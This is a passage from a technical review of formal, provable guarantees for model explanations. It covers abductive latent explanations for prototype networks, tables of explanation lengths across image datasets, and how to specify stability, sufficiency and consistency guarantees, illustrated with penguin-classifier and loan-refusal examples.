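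A single radius can also be hard to interpret. Refaeli and colleagues rescale measurements such as cholesterol so that a change of 0.1 means a tenth of a standard deviation. But they store categories such as chest-pain type as whole numbers, where a change of 0.1 has no obvious meaning. All five features in the heart patient's explanation were categories.

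## Can guaranteed explanations be computed for prototype networks?

*Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks* (Soria, Chihani et al., 2025) describes a small prototype network that tells emperor penguins from royal penguins. As in any ProtoPNet, the score for each species is a weighted sum of the prototypes' *activations*. A prototype's activation is its highest similarity to any patch of the image.

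| Prototype | Weight for emperor | Weight for royal | Activation, image 1 | Activation, image 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emperor's beak | 10 | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| Emperor's neck patch | 10 | 0 | 3 | 7 |
| Black back, white belly | 7 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Royal's beak | 0 | 10 | 8 | 8 |
| Royal's yellow crest | 0 | 15 | 2 | 2 |
| **Emperor score** | | | **47** | **137** |
| **Royal score** | | | **115** | **115** |

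ProtoPNet explains a prediction by showing the most active prototypes, and the developer decides in advance how many to show. If it shows only one, two images can get the same explanation, "royal beak, 8", even though the network classifies the first as a royal penguin and the second as an emperor. The explanation is accurate in both cases, since the royal beak had the highest activation, but it is not sufficient to guarantee the prediction.

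Soria and colleagues define an *abductive latent explanation* as a set of facts about the encoded image that is enough to fix the prediction. Let *f* be the encoder, κ the whole classifier, *v* the image and *c* its predicted class. A set of facts *E* is such an explanation if

κ(*x*) = *c* for every image *x* whose encoding *f*(*x*) agrees with *f*(*v*) on all the facts in *E*

This is the definition of a sufficient explanation with similarities in place of input features. Soria and colleagues argue that similarities suit people better than pixels, and that the guarantee takes much less computation.

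### Checking the worst case for each rival class

The simplest kind of explanation lists the *k* most active prototypes with their activations. This implies that every other prototype's activation is between zero and the lowest activation on the list.

The final layer is linear, so the amount by which a rival class *r* beats the predicted class *c* is

Σⱼ (*w*ⱼᵣ − *w*ⱼ꜀) *a*ⱼ + (*b*ᵣ − *b*꜀)

where *a*ⱼ is the activation of prototype *j*, the *w*s are its weights for the two classes, and the *b*s are constants. To find the worst case, the program gives an unlisted prototype its highest possible activation if its weight for the rival is at least as large as its weight for the predicted class, and its lowest possible activation otherwise. If the rival still can't win, the program rules it out. The explanation is sufficient once the program has ruled out every rival. This takes one weighted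 sum per rival and no verifier, much like adding up the worst drops in an additive model.

With "royal beak, 8" as the only fact, the first three prototypes could all reach 8 and the yellow crest could fall to 0. The emperor would then win by 216 to 120. Adding "neck patch, 3" limits the remaining prototypes to 3. The royal penguin then wins by 95 to 81 even in the worst case, so these two facts are sufficient.

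The second fact is evidence for an emperor penguin. It belongs in the explanation because it shows that nothing except the royal beak had an activation above 3. Someone who reads the list as reasons for the prediction would misunderstand it.

The program finds this explanation by adding the next most active prototype until no other class can score higher. This is the shortest sufficient list that follows the ranking, though a different set of facts might be shorter.

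### Using distances to limit other distances

A ranked list doesn't account for the positions of the prototypes in latent space. A patch very close to one prototype can't be close to another prototype that is far from the first. Soria and colleagues use this constraint in a second kind of explanation, made up of the similarities between particular patches and prototypes. In ProtoPNet, each similarity corresponds to exactly one distance.

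By the triangle inequality, a patch *z* and two prototypes *p* and *q* satisfy

|*d*(*z*, *p*) − *d*(*p*, *q*)| ≤ *d*(*z*, *q*) ≤ *d*(*z*, *p*) + *d*(*p*, *q*)

The distances between prototypes are known once training ends. If *p* and *q* are 5 apart and the patch is 1 from *p*, it must be between 4 and 6 from *q*. This almost rules out a match with *q*, because with the constant *a* in ProtoPNet's similarity formula set to 0.0001, the patch's similarity to *q* is between 0.03 and 0.06, compared with a maximum of 9.2.

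The other method treats each known distance as the radius of a sphere around a prototype. The patch lies where the spheres meet, and the program encloses this intersection in the smallest possible ball. Suppose prototypes A and B are 5 apart, and the patch is 3 from A and 4 from B. The ball has a radius of 2.4, and its centre is on the line from A to B, 1.8 from A. The patch's distance to any third prototype must be within 2.4 of the centre's distance to that prototype.

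| Position of the third prototype | Distance from the patch, by triangle inequality | Distance from the patch, by ball |
|---|---|---|
| 10 from the ball's centre, at right angles to the line AB | 7.2 to 13.2 | 7.6 to 12.4 |
| On the line through A and B, 6 beyond B | 8 to 10 | 6.8 to 11.6 |

Neither method is always better. The ball combines both distances, but it also includes points at the wrong distance from A or B. Its advantage is that each new fact can only shrink it or leave it the same size, whereas a new fact may add nothing to the triangle bounds.

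The program uses these distances to calculate limits on every similarity and then on every activation, and checks the rivals as before. It adds patch-prototype pairs, normally the closest first, until the explanation is sufficient. It then tries to remove each pair by greedy deletion. The number of checks grows at most with the square of the explanation's length.

### How long the explanations are

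Soria and colleagues trained one ProtoPNet on each of seven image datasets, with ten prototypes per class. The table shows the average number of facts in a sufficient explanation.

| Dataset | Prototypes | Ranked list, all predictions | Ranked list, correct | Ranked list, wrong | Triangle method, correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 100 | 8.8 | 8.8 | – | 6.2 |
| CIFAR-10 (objects) | 100 | 41.4 | 36.9 | 61.9 | 6.6 |
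| CIFAR-100 (objects) | 1,000 | 896.6 | 867.6 | 940.8 | 276.7 |
| Stanford Cars | 1,960 | 24.9 | 12.3 | 140.6 | 992.1 |
| Oxford Pets | 370 | 77.7 | 67.9 | 122.8 | 748.9 |
| CUB (birds) | 2,000 | 239.3 | 217.0 | 352.0 | 670.9 |
| Oxford Flowers | 1,020 | 287.7 | 193.6 | 525.5 | 394.8 |

ProtoPNet explanations commonly show about ten prototypes. The average sufficient list was longer than this on every dataset except MNIST. On the four datasets with finely divided classes (cars, pets, birds and flowers), the average ranged from 24.9 to 287.7 prototypes.

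Soria and colleagues conclude that nearly all of these networks' original explanations were misleading, meaning they also fit a different prediction. The averages alone don't establish this, because a few very long lists can raise an average. Correct predictions on Stanford Cars needed 12.3 prototypes on average, so ten may have been enough for many of them. *Towards Abductive Latent Explanations*, an earlier workshop paper by the same group, gives stronger evidence. Ten prototypes were never enough for a bird classifier with 68% accuracy, and the average list had 427.

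The lengths of the two kinds of explanation are hard to compare when an image has many patches. An activation of 3 in the ranked list implies that no patch has a similarity above 3, while a fact in the triangle method concerns only one patch. Soria and colleagues therefore multiply the length of the ranked list by the number of patches. For correctly classified birds, with 49 patches per image, this turns 217 facts into 10,632, far more than the triangle method's 671. But a user would still have only 217 items to read in the ranked list, compared with 671 for the triangle method.

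The triangle method's average of 6.2 facts on MNIST looks too low. A patch with no facts attached could match any prototype perfectly, so a sufficient explanation should almost always need at least one fact for each of the 16 patches. The average may leave out some of these facts.

In every experiment that included wrong predictions, those predictions needed longer explanations than correct ones. With the triangle method, wrongly classified birds needed all 98,000 possible pairs, and wrongly classified pets needed all 18,130. Soria and colleagues suggest that the length of an explanation could indicate that the model is uncertain. Wrong predictions probably need longer explanations because they tend to win by small margins, so activations left out of the explanation can vary less before the prediction could change. If so, the margin between the two highest scores might indicate uncertainty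 with much less computation, but the paper does not compare this margin with explanation length.

### Is the network or the method to blame?

Soria and colleagues call the length of the explanations a key finding about prototype networks, one that "nuances their previous claim of interpretability", rather than a flaw in their method. In the workshop paper, they write that it would be "dishonest" to call a list of hundreds of prototypes interpretable. They still prefer a long sufficient explanation to a short insufficient one. They attribute the length partly to "disorganized" latent spaces, in which the prototypes of different classes are not clearly separated.

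A simple case supports this diagnosis. Suppose each class's score depends only on its own ten prototypes, all weighted equally. If the predicted class's ten prototypes are also the ten most active, listing them is always sufficient, because none of another class's ten prototypes can be more active than any of them. With roughly these weights, a longer list is therefore necessary only when prototypes of other classes are among the most active. The car classifier came close to this ideal on its correct predictions.

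But the method can also make explanations longer than necessary. The definition concerns images, whereas the program checks every combination of activations within its limits, including some that perhaps no image can produce. For example, the worst case for "royal beak, 8" has an activation of 8 for both the royal beak and the emperor beak. An explanation that passes the check is certainly sufficient, but one that fails may be sufficient too. An explanation reported as minimal may therefore have a shorter version that is sufficient but fails the check.

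*Abductive Explanations of Classifiers under Constraints* describes a related problem with ordinary input features. A method that ignores the fact that some combinations of features are impossible may produce a very large number of redundant explanations.

The results for CIFAR-10 suggest that loose limits make explanations much longer. The encoder gives a single vector for each of these images, so both methods use facts about the same pairs. On the same network, the ranked list needed 41.4 facts on average and the triangle method 8.7. Most of the ranked list's length therefore came from ignoring the positions of the prototypes. Soria and colleagues also had to widen some limits to allow for errors in how standard software computes distances.

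However, an attacker might be able to produce some odd combinations that no photograph does. The definition covers any array of pixels, not only natural photographs, and attackers have used faint noise to make a head prototype match a bird's stomach.

### Other kinds of prototype network

ProtoPNet uses Euclidean distance, but many newer networks measure similarity differently. Soria, Grastien and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond L2*, extend the method to four other designs:

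- TesNet uses *cosine similarity*, the cosine of the angle between two vectors. Subtracting the cosine from 1 does not give a true distance, because two steps of 30° count as 0.13 each while the full 60° counts as 0.5. The angles themselves do obey the triangle inequality. If a patch is 20° from one prototype, and that prototype is 70° from another, the patch is between 50° and 90° from the second, so their similarity is between 0 and 0.64. The method requires all patch vectors to have length 1.
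- In Gaussian networks, each prototype has a centre and a spread, and similarity falls more slowly with distance when the spread is wide. The program converts each similarity back into a Euclidean distance and applies the earlier methods. This works if the spread is the same in every direction.
- PIP-Net treats each coordinate of a patch's vector as a prototype and scales the coordinates so that they add up to 1. If a patch has a similarity of 0.9 to one prototype, no other prototype can have more than 0.1 for that patch.
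- ProtoPool subtracts a prototype's average similarity across the image from its highest similarity. The upper limit on an activation is the highest possible maximum minus the lowest possible average.

PIP-Net allows another shortcut because its final weights are never negative and most are zero. The program first lists every prototype that counts towards the predicted class, which gives that class's exact score. Every other activation is at most 1, so the program can calculate the highest score each rival class could reach. It then adds facts about the strongest rival's prototypes until no rival can win.

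Soria and colleagues compared the designs on three datasets. Each cell gives the average length of the shortest kind of explanation for that network, followed by the network's accuracy.

| Network | Flowers | Pets | Birds |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 199 (82.8%) | 99 (89.3%) | 314 (83.9%) |
| TesNet | 187 (81.9%) | about 16 (93.2%) | 58 (86.8%) |
| Gaussian | 257 (72.8%) | 63 (87.5%) | 95 (81.4%) |
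| PIP-Net | 103 (80.5%) | 30 (88.7%) | 18 (82.7%) |
| ProtoPool | – | – | 67 (82.5%) |

Soria and colleagues conclude that PIP-Net gives the shortest explanations on all three datasets and that sparse, non-negative weights make a network easier to explain with guarantees. TesNet is an exception on pets, where its ranked list contains 4.4% of the prototypes, or about 16. TesNet was also the most accurate network on pets and birds, so short explanations did not require sacrificing accuracy there.

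Explanation lengths vary widely from image to image. PIP-Net's average of 18 on birds has a standard deviation of 38, so many explanations must be much shorter than that and a few much longer. Lengths also vary between networks of the same design. Across the three papers, ProtoPNets trained on birds needed ranked lists of 427, 239 and 314 prototypes on average. The comparison used one network of each design per dataset, so some of the differences may come from the training run rather than the design. The experiments also left out a common step, removing redundant prototypes after training, which would shorten the lists.

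Soria and colleagues prefer to compare designs by *relative size*, the length of an explanation as a share of the longest one possible. This shows how efficiently a method uses the available facts. PIP-Net's method based on shares that add up to 1 does best, with 0.1% to 0.2%. On flowers and pets, however, its explanations still contain 250 and 190 facts, all of which a user has to read. Their relative size is small because the number of possible pairs is enormous.

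Ranked lists took about two seconds or less to compute on average. Methods that use the positions of prototypes were often much slower. On bird images, the ball method averaged 41 minutes per explanation for ProtoPNet, and neither position-based method finished within the time limit for TesNet or the Gaussian network.

### What the encoder can still change

An abductive latent explanation covers only what happens after the encoder. The facts in it also have exact values, so "royal beak, 8" no longer applies if a faint change to the photograph lowers the activation to 7.9. The original guarantee then does not cover the changed image, which the network may assign to either class.

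The explanation would be less fragile if it used ranges instead of exact values. Suppose each activation in the first penguin image can move by up to *t*. Under the two-fact explanation, the royal penguin's worst-case lead is then 14 − 32*t*, so the prediction stays the same as long as no activation moves by more than 0.43. To extend this guarantee to the photograph, someone would have to prove that no allowed change to the pixels moves an activation by more than 0.43.

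*Provably Adversarially Robust Nearest Prototype Classifiers* (2022) calculates the smallest change that alters a nearest-prototype classifier's prediction. This guarantee covers the prediction, not the explanation. According to *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training*, it also holds only in the space where the prototypes are. Extending it from a latent space to the input requires a limit on how much the encoder stretches distances, which ordinary ProtoPNet training does not impose.

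### Whether the prototypes mean anything to people

The
names in the penguin example, such as "royal beak", only help the reader. A real network supplies a vector and a picture, and a person has to decide what they represent. Soria and colleagues acknowledge in the workshop paper that their explanations assume the encoder is "a proper encoding" of the image. The proof would still hold if the "royal beak" prototype responded to snow in the background.

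In one example discussed in *This looks like what?*, a network called ProtoTree computed similarity scores of 0.960 to 0.993 between a test bird and prototypes that may not look like it to a person. An explanation built from those scores could be sufficient and still make no sense to the user.

Short explanations do not solve this problem either. In a survey in *DisParQ* (2026), which introduces a newer prototype model, 120 people rated how consistently each prototype's pictures showed one part. They rated PIP-Net's prototypes significantly lower than the new model's, although PIP-Net had some of the shortest guaranteed explanations in the comparison of designs.

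In *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) instead look for sets of named concepts that are sufficient for a prediction, such as "harbour" for a picture of a ship. They erase the other concepts from an ordinary classifier's internal values and check whether the prediction stays the same. Checking every combination of erased concepts would take exponential time, so they assume that restoring a concept never overturns the original prediction, which reduces the check to one pass through the model. They support this assumption with experiments, not a proof. The names come from CLIP, a separate model trained on images and text, so their accuracy depends on how well internal values translate between the two models.

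## How could a full guarantee be written down?

The lender can prove that a refusal letter keeps the same two reasons from one month to the next, and that three features are enough for the refusal. These are different promises, and neither still holds once the lender retrains the model. To compare such promises, someone has to write out exactly what each one covers. A guarantee of stability has this form. For every pair of inputs *x* and *x*′ that meets a stated condition,

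*d*(*E*(*x*), *E*(*x*′)) ≤ *t*

where *E* is the explanation map, *d* measures the difference between two explanations, and *t* is the largest difference allowed. A guarantee of sufficiency limits the prediction instead of the explanation, and a guarantee of consistency compares training sets instead of inputs.

### Six choices

| Choice | Possible answers | The lender's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation map | names of reasons, contributions, or concepts with relevance scores | the two names in the letter |
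| Measure of difference | distance, top-*k* set, or ranking | the same two names, in either order |
| Perturbation set | all inputs within ε, or a list of realistic changes | one month more or less of credit history |
| Prediction | assumed to stay the same, proved to stay the same, or ignored | assumed: only refused applications count |
| Quantifier | every case, or a stated share of cases | every case |
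| What else may vary | nothing, the weights, or the training data | nothing |

The explanation map has to include everything the user sees. The 2019 attack on self-explaining networks worked because the stability score covered the relevance scores but not the concepts.

A guarantee that assumes the prediction stays the same is weaker than one that proves it does. The second loan applicant moves from refusal to approval at 25 months, so the first kind of guarantee does not cover that pair of applications, and the second kind would be false. A guarantee about predictions also cannot replace one about explanations. Shakhovska and colleagues tracked a classifier of Telegram messages from January to May. The share of messages for which the model's set of possible labels contained the right one fell from 93% to 82%, while its pattern of feature importance hardly changed. With less training data,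 the reverse happened.

A method can be called "certification" without guaranteeing anything about every possible perturbation. *A Formal Methodological Framework for Auditing Robustness and Fidelity in Explainable AI* (2026), whose subtitle ends in "Trust Certification", adds random noise to an input, averages the change in the explanation and subtracts that average from 1. It then combines this robustness score with a fidelity score into a "Trust Score". If the explanation changed completely for one noisy copy in twenty and stayed the same for the rest, the robustness score would still be at least 0.95. The score is a useful measure of average change, but it cannot rule out a large change under some perturbation.

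A guarantee that uses a probability also needs to state what the probability is taken over. In the work of Jin and colleagues, it is the share of feature sets that leave the prediction unchanged, so a share of 1 is the same as "for all". In conformal prediction, it is a share of future inputs. In randomized smoothing, 99.9% confidence refers only to the random draws used in the calculation, and the certified statement still covers every member of the perturbation set.

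### Stability compares two runs

A complete stability statement for the lender could read as follows:

*For the trained model* f *and every two applications* x *and* x′ *within distance ε of each other: if* f *refuses both, and the second- and third-largest contributions at* x *differ by more than γ, then both letters name the same two reasons.*

Without the condition on γ, the statement would be nearly worthless. It would require any two refused applications within ε of each other to get the same reasons. If the refused applications form one connected region, any two of them can be linked by a series of steps smaller than ε, and the reasons could not change at any step. Every refused applicant would therefore get the same reasons.

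*Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence* (Athavale, Bartocci and colleagues, 2024) addresses the same difficulty for predictions. Some inputs always lie arbitrarily close to a decision boundary, so no useful classifier gives the same class to every pair of neighbours. The paper's version of the property therefore covers only pairs in which the network classifies at least one input with confidence above a threshold κ, and a binary search can find the lowest κ for which the property holds. When the output is a list of reasons, the margin γ serves the same purpose as κ.

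Neither application in the stability statement is known in advance, so a verifier has to consider two runs of the model together. Athavale and colleagues duplicate the network, feed one input to each copy and prove a relation between the outputs. Computer scientists call this kind of property a *hyperproperty*, because no single run can violate it. If the lender asks only about the first applicant, that applicant's letter is already known, so the verifier has to consider only one run.

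There is now a standard way to put such questions to verifiers. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, objected that VNN-LIB, the common query language, could describe only one network at a time and could not refer to hidden units. Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026), in *VNN-LIB 2.0*, define a version that removes both limits. A query can declare a second copy of a network as "equal-to" the first, which lets the verifier reuse its bounds, and it can name values in hidden layers, such as concept scores. The lender would ask the verifier to look for a failure, meaning two refused applications that are close together, with a sufficient margin, but have different reasons. If the verifier proves that no such pair exists, the guarantee holds.

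The query must also specify whether the proof is about exact or rounded arithmetic. Many verifiers treat a network as a function of real numbers, but the deployed program rounds. Version 2.0 requires whoever writes a query to permit the real-number reading explicitly. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe how a small tolerance in earlier contests let one tool prove a property while another "refuted" it with an input that violated only a loosened version. Under the 2026 rules, a counterexample that meets the output conditions only to within 0.0001 still earns points, but it cannot overturn another tool's proof. Errors of this size matter most when two contributions are almost equal, which is another reason to choose a γ well above the rounding error.

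### Sufficiency fixes one reference output

For sufficiency, the lender starts from one application and one decision:

*For the trained model* f *and the first applicant* x₀: f *refuses every application that has the same debt, credit history and income as* x₀, *whatever the number of inquiries.*

The decision on *x*₀ is known before the proof begins, so the verifier compares each run with a constant. The difference from stability comes from how people use the two guarantees. A proof that the explanations of *all* applicants are sufficient would let *x*₀ vary, so the verifier would again have to compare two runs.

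*Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) extends the definition to numerical predictions by replacing "the same prediction" with a test of similarity, such as |*f*(*x*′) − *f*(*x*₀)| ≤ δ. A lender that predicts losses in dollars would have to choose δ, and a larger δ allows shorter explanations.

A failed proof is also useful because it produces a counterexample, an application that shares the listed features but gets a different decision. Létoffé and colleagues use the term *contrastive explanation* for a minimal set of features whose change can reverse the prediction. Every sufficient explanation must include at least one feature from each contrastive explanation. For the first applicant, changing any one of debt, credit history or income can reverse the refusal, so a sufficient explanation must contain all three.

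A guarantee for part of a network can be written in the same way. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) does this for *circuits*, small subnetworks that researchers hold responsible for a behaviour. It requires a proof that, for every input within ε of any of *k* listed examples, the circuit's output, with the rest of the network held at fixed values, differs from the full network's output by at most δ. The definition specifies the examples, radius, tolerance and replacement values, so a reader can tell what would count as a violation.

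### Consistency across training data

The third statement lets the training data change:

For every training set *D′* within *r* edits of the original training set *D*, the model that the training procedure *T* produces from *D′* gives the first applicant, *x₀*, the same two reasons as the model that *T* produces from *D*.

An edit adds, removes or replaces one record. *T* has to include the random seed or an average over seeds, since otherwise the reasons could change without any edit.

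A verifier can compare two trained models. In VNN-LIB 2.0, a query can declare one network "isomorphic-to" another, meaning that it has the same structure but different weights. But the third statement covers a huge number of models that nobody has trained. *Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) proves a statement of similar form for a simpler case. It keeps the network fixed and varies the *concept dataset*, the set of examples (such as pictures of crocodiles) that an algorithm uses to find a circuit.

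Their method deletes each example with probability *p*, runs the algorithm on what is left, and repeats this 1,000 times. It keeps a component of the network if the probability of selection is above a threshold τ, excludes it if the probability of exclusion is above τ, and abstains otherwise. The proof depends on the chance that all *r* edited examples get deleted, which is *p*ʳ. When that happens, the algorithm receives the same data whether or not anyone made the edits. The edits can therefore change a component's selection probability by at most 1 − *p*ʳ. Selection stays the majority result as long as τ − (1 − *p*ʳ) is at least one half, which gives

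*r* = ⌊log(1.5 − τ) / log *p*⌋

where the brackets mean rounding down. With the default values for images, *p* = 0.6 and τ = 0.95, one edit leaves a probability above 0.55, and two edits could lower it to 0.31. The certified radius is therefore 1, with 99.9% confidence.

Anani and colleagues state that the method's decision on each certified component stays the same, but this calculation guarantees only that the majority stays the same. Suppose the algorithm always selects a component unless one particular picture is present. Adding that picture lowers the selection probability from 100% to 60%. The component still has a majority, but under the 95% rule the method would now abstain.

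A lender could adapt the idea by training a model on each random subset and recording the two reasons it gives the applicant. This would take far more computation, because 1,000 models normally require 1,000 rounds of training. Anani and colleagues reuse earlier computations, so their 1,000 runs take only about 2.4 times as long as one. A larger radius also leaves each model with less data. Even with τ close to 1, *p*ʳ has to be at least one half, so covering ten edits means training each model on less than 7% of the records. For 59 edits, the largest radius that Anani and colleagues report, the share is about 1%. The certified reasons would also be those given by the majority of the models, which may differ from those of the model the lender uses.

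Abstaining worked well for circuits. On ImageNet photographs, the best certified circuits kept 34% of the components and reached 95% accuracy, while ordinary circuits kept 70% and reached 83%. A lender is not free to abstain in this way, because US rules require the letter to include every principal reason, even one that might disappear after retraining.

### A bound for self-explaining models

In a self-explaining network, concept *i* contributes θᵢ*h*ᵢ to the prediction. To prove a stability statement about these contributions, a developer needs two limits that hold throughout the perturbation set:

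- The relevance scores θ change by at most *L* times the change in the concepts *h*.
- The concepts change by at most *K* times the change in the input.

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola include the first limit in their definition of a self-explaining model, but not the second.

Suppose the input moves by at most ε, and write Δ for a change. The new contribution is (θᵢ + Δθᵢ)(*h*ᵢ + Δ*h*ᵢ), so the contribution changes by

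θᵢ Δ*h*ᵢ + (*h*ᵢ + Δ*h*ᵢ) Δθᵢ

The concept can move by at most *K*ε, and the relevance score by at most *L* times that, or *LK*ε. Replacing each change with its limit gives

change in contribution *i* ≤ (|θᵢ| + (|*h*ᵢ| + *K*ε) *L*) *K*ε

For example, let θᵢ = 1, *h*ᵢ = 0.5, *L* = 0.1 and ε = 0.1, so the contribution is 0.5. If *K* = 1, the contribution can change by at most (1 + 0.6 × 0.1) × 0.1 = 0.106. If *K* = 50, the limit is (1 + 5.5 × 0.1) × 5 = 7.75, more than fifteen times the contribution. *L* is the same in both cases, so reporting only the stability of the relevance scores would hide the difference. Even with *L* = 0, the limit is |θᵢ|*K*ε, so there is no guarantee without a bound on *K*.

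The bound can also certify the order in which concepts rank. Suppose a second concept has θ = 0.4 and *h* = 0.5, so it contributes 0.2. With *K* = 1, that contribution can change by at most 0.046. The two concepts' changes add up to at most 0.152, which is less than the gap of 0.3 between their contributions, so the first concept always ranks higher. With *K* = 50, this works only for ε up to about 0.0039, roughly one brightness level in an ordinary image.

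Both constants must be proven upper bounds, so neither the local Lipschitz estimate nor the training penalty can provide *L*, though interval bounds can provide *K*. The definition by Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola also guarantees a suitable *L* only within some distance δ of each input, and δ could be smaller than ε.

### Excluding empty certificates

Some guarantees are true but useless, such as a proof that the list of all features is sufficient or that a constant explanation is stable.

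To exclude such cases, a guarantee of sufficiency should require the explanation to be minimal and the developer to report how often a random set of the same size is also sufficient.

For stability, the explanation should consist of the terms the model actually adds up, and the guarantee should cover all of those terms. It can also include the requirement by Schuster and Boge that different cases get different explanations. If *z* stands for an input together with its output, their condition is

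*d*′(*z*₁, *z*₂) > *a* implies *d*(*E*(*z*₁), *E*(*z*₂)) > *b*

Schuster and Boge leave the tolerances to the context, and they allow a version of the guarantee with a small probability of exceptions because two distant cases can deserve the same explanation. For example, two applicants with very different incomes may both have been denied a loan because of a recent default.

A condition can also be so strict that no input meets it. If γ is larger than any gap between contributions, the lender's stability statement is true but applies to no applicants. The lender should therefore report the share of real applications that satisfy the condition.

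When a guarantee covers consistency, some combinations of requirements are impossible to meet. Suppose debt and inquiries are interchangeable in the data, so half of the possible training runs rank debt higher and half rank inquiries higher. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) shows that any fixed ranking of the two then agrees with the trained models at most half the time. The lender could call the two features tied, but that would describe the training procedure rather than the model that refused the loan.

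### Does a concept mean what its name says?

None of these statements includes a concept's name. The bound for self-explaining models still holds if someone swaps the labels "wing colour" and "tail colour". A guarantee that covered the name would have to be something like "the score is above 0.5 exactly when the bird has a red tail". A verifier can work with the condition on the score, but nobody has a formula for whether the bird has a red tail.

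Cordeiro and colleagues call this an *embedding gap*. People state what they want in terms of objects such as birds and tails, while the network receives and returns only numbers. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola require each concept to be "an interpretable representation" of the input, but leave what counts as interpretable to the application. They accept that making a learned concept understandable to people is a more subjective task.

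A test can check part of the meaning. If a person labels 299 randomly chosen photographs and the concept score agrees every time, we can be 95% confident that its error rate on such photographs is below 1%. But the test does not cover altered photographs, and it cannot separate two concepts that always occur together, such as "doctor" and "male" in the translation example. Lee and colleagues argue that a claim about a network's internal workings should be refutable, with predictable effects from interventions and clear criteria for failure. A concept name can meet this standard if the person who assigns it says in advance which unusual cases would refute it.

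### Are such guarantees worth having?

In *Logic-Based Explainability*, Marques-Silva (2024) argues that most work on explanation lacks rigour, and that using it in high-risk settings therefore creates distrust. Létoffé and colleagues support this view with a small decision tree with three features. For one input, the first feature alone guarantees the prediction and the other two are irrelevant. SHAP nevertheless gives the first feature a score of 0 and the others scores of 0.08 and −0.5, which would mislead anyone who relied on them to find the feature that matters.

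This example is stronger evidence against SHAP than for proofs, because a reader of the tree could see the answer without a verifier. The answer is less obvious in larger models. A loan officer who reads all four contributions of the lender's model has exact numbers but must still work out that income is needed to guarantee the refusal.

Against this, Cordeiro and colleagues point out that a specification should cover the inputs a network will really meet, but that in most cases nobody can define this set mathematically. Researchers usually verify small regions around the training examples instead. *Creating a Formally Verified Neural Network for Autonomous Navigation* (2024), which describes one such project, reports difficulty identifying the regions worth verifying and a "lack of real guarantees for unseen data". A proof that no pixel change below 0.0009 alters a heatmap gives little assurance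 about how the heatmap will change in fog or with a different camera.

This objection is weaker when an attacker might choose inputs that would never occur naturally, or when experts can describe the relevant inputs directly. In the oldest benchmark for neural network verification, an aircraft collision-avoidance system, the engineers wrote nine properties in terms of distances, angles and speeds. One requires that the network never advise "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. For a lender, "the same application one month later" is a similarly meaningful set of inputs, and it is more suitable than a ball of radius ε around rescaled features.

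A well-chosen set still does not ensure that people understand the result. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* warns that explanations often do not mean what people intuitively expect, a problem that is most serious when non-experts rely on them in high-stakes decisions. It proposes adding a card of complementary information to each explanation. A proof might make the misunderstanding worse. Anani and colleagues caution that readers could mistake a certified explanation for a complete account of the model, when it covers only part of the computation and only the stated changes. For example, the lender's sufficiency proof shows that the refusal was certain given three features, but an applicant could easily conclude from it that inquiries never matter.

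Mathematical constants on such a card could add real information, at least for an expert reader. A stated *K*, *L* and ε would narrow down the possible models, much as a limit on curvature does for gradient explanations in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*

Whoever produces the proof also needs enough access to the model. Shakhovska and colleagues point out that if a lender buys its scoring model from a vendor that keeps the weights secret, the vendor or an auditor with access to the weights would have to do the certification.
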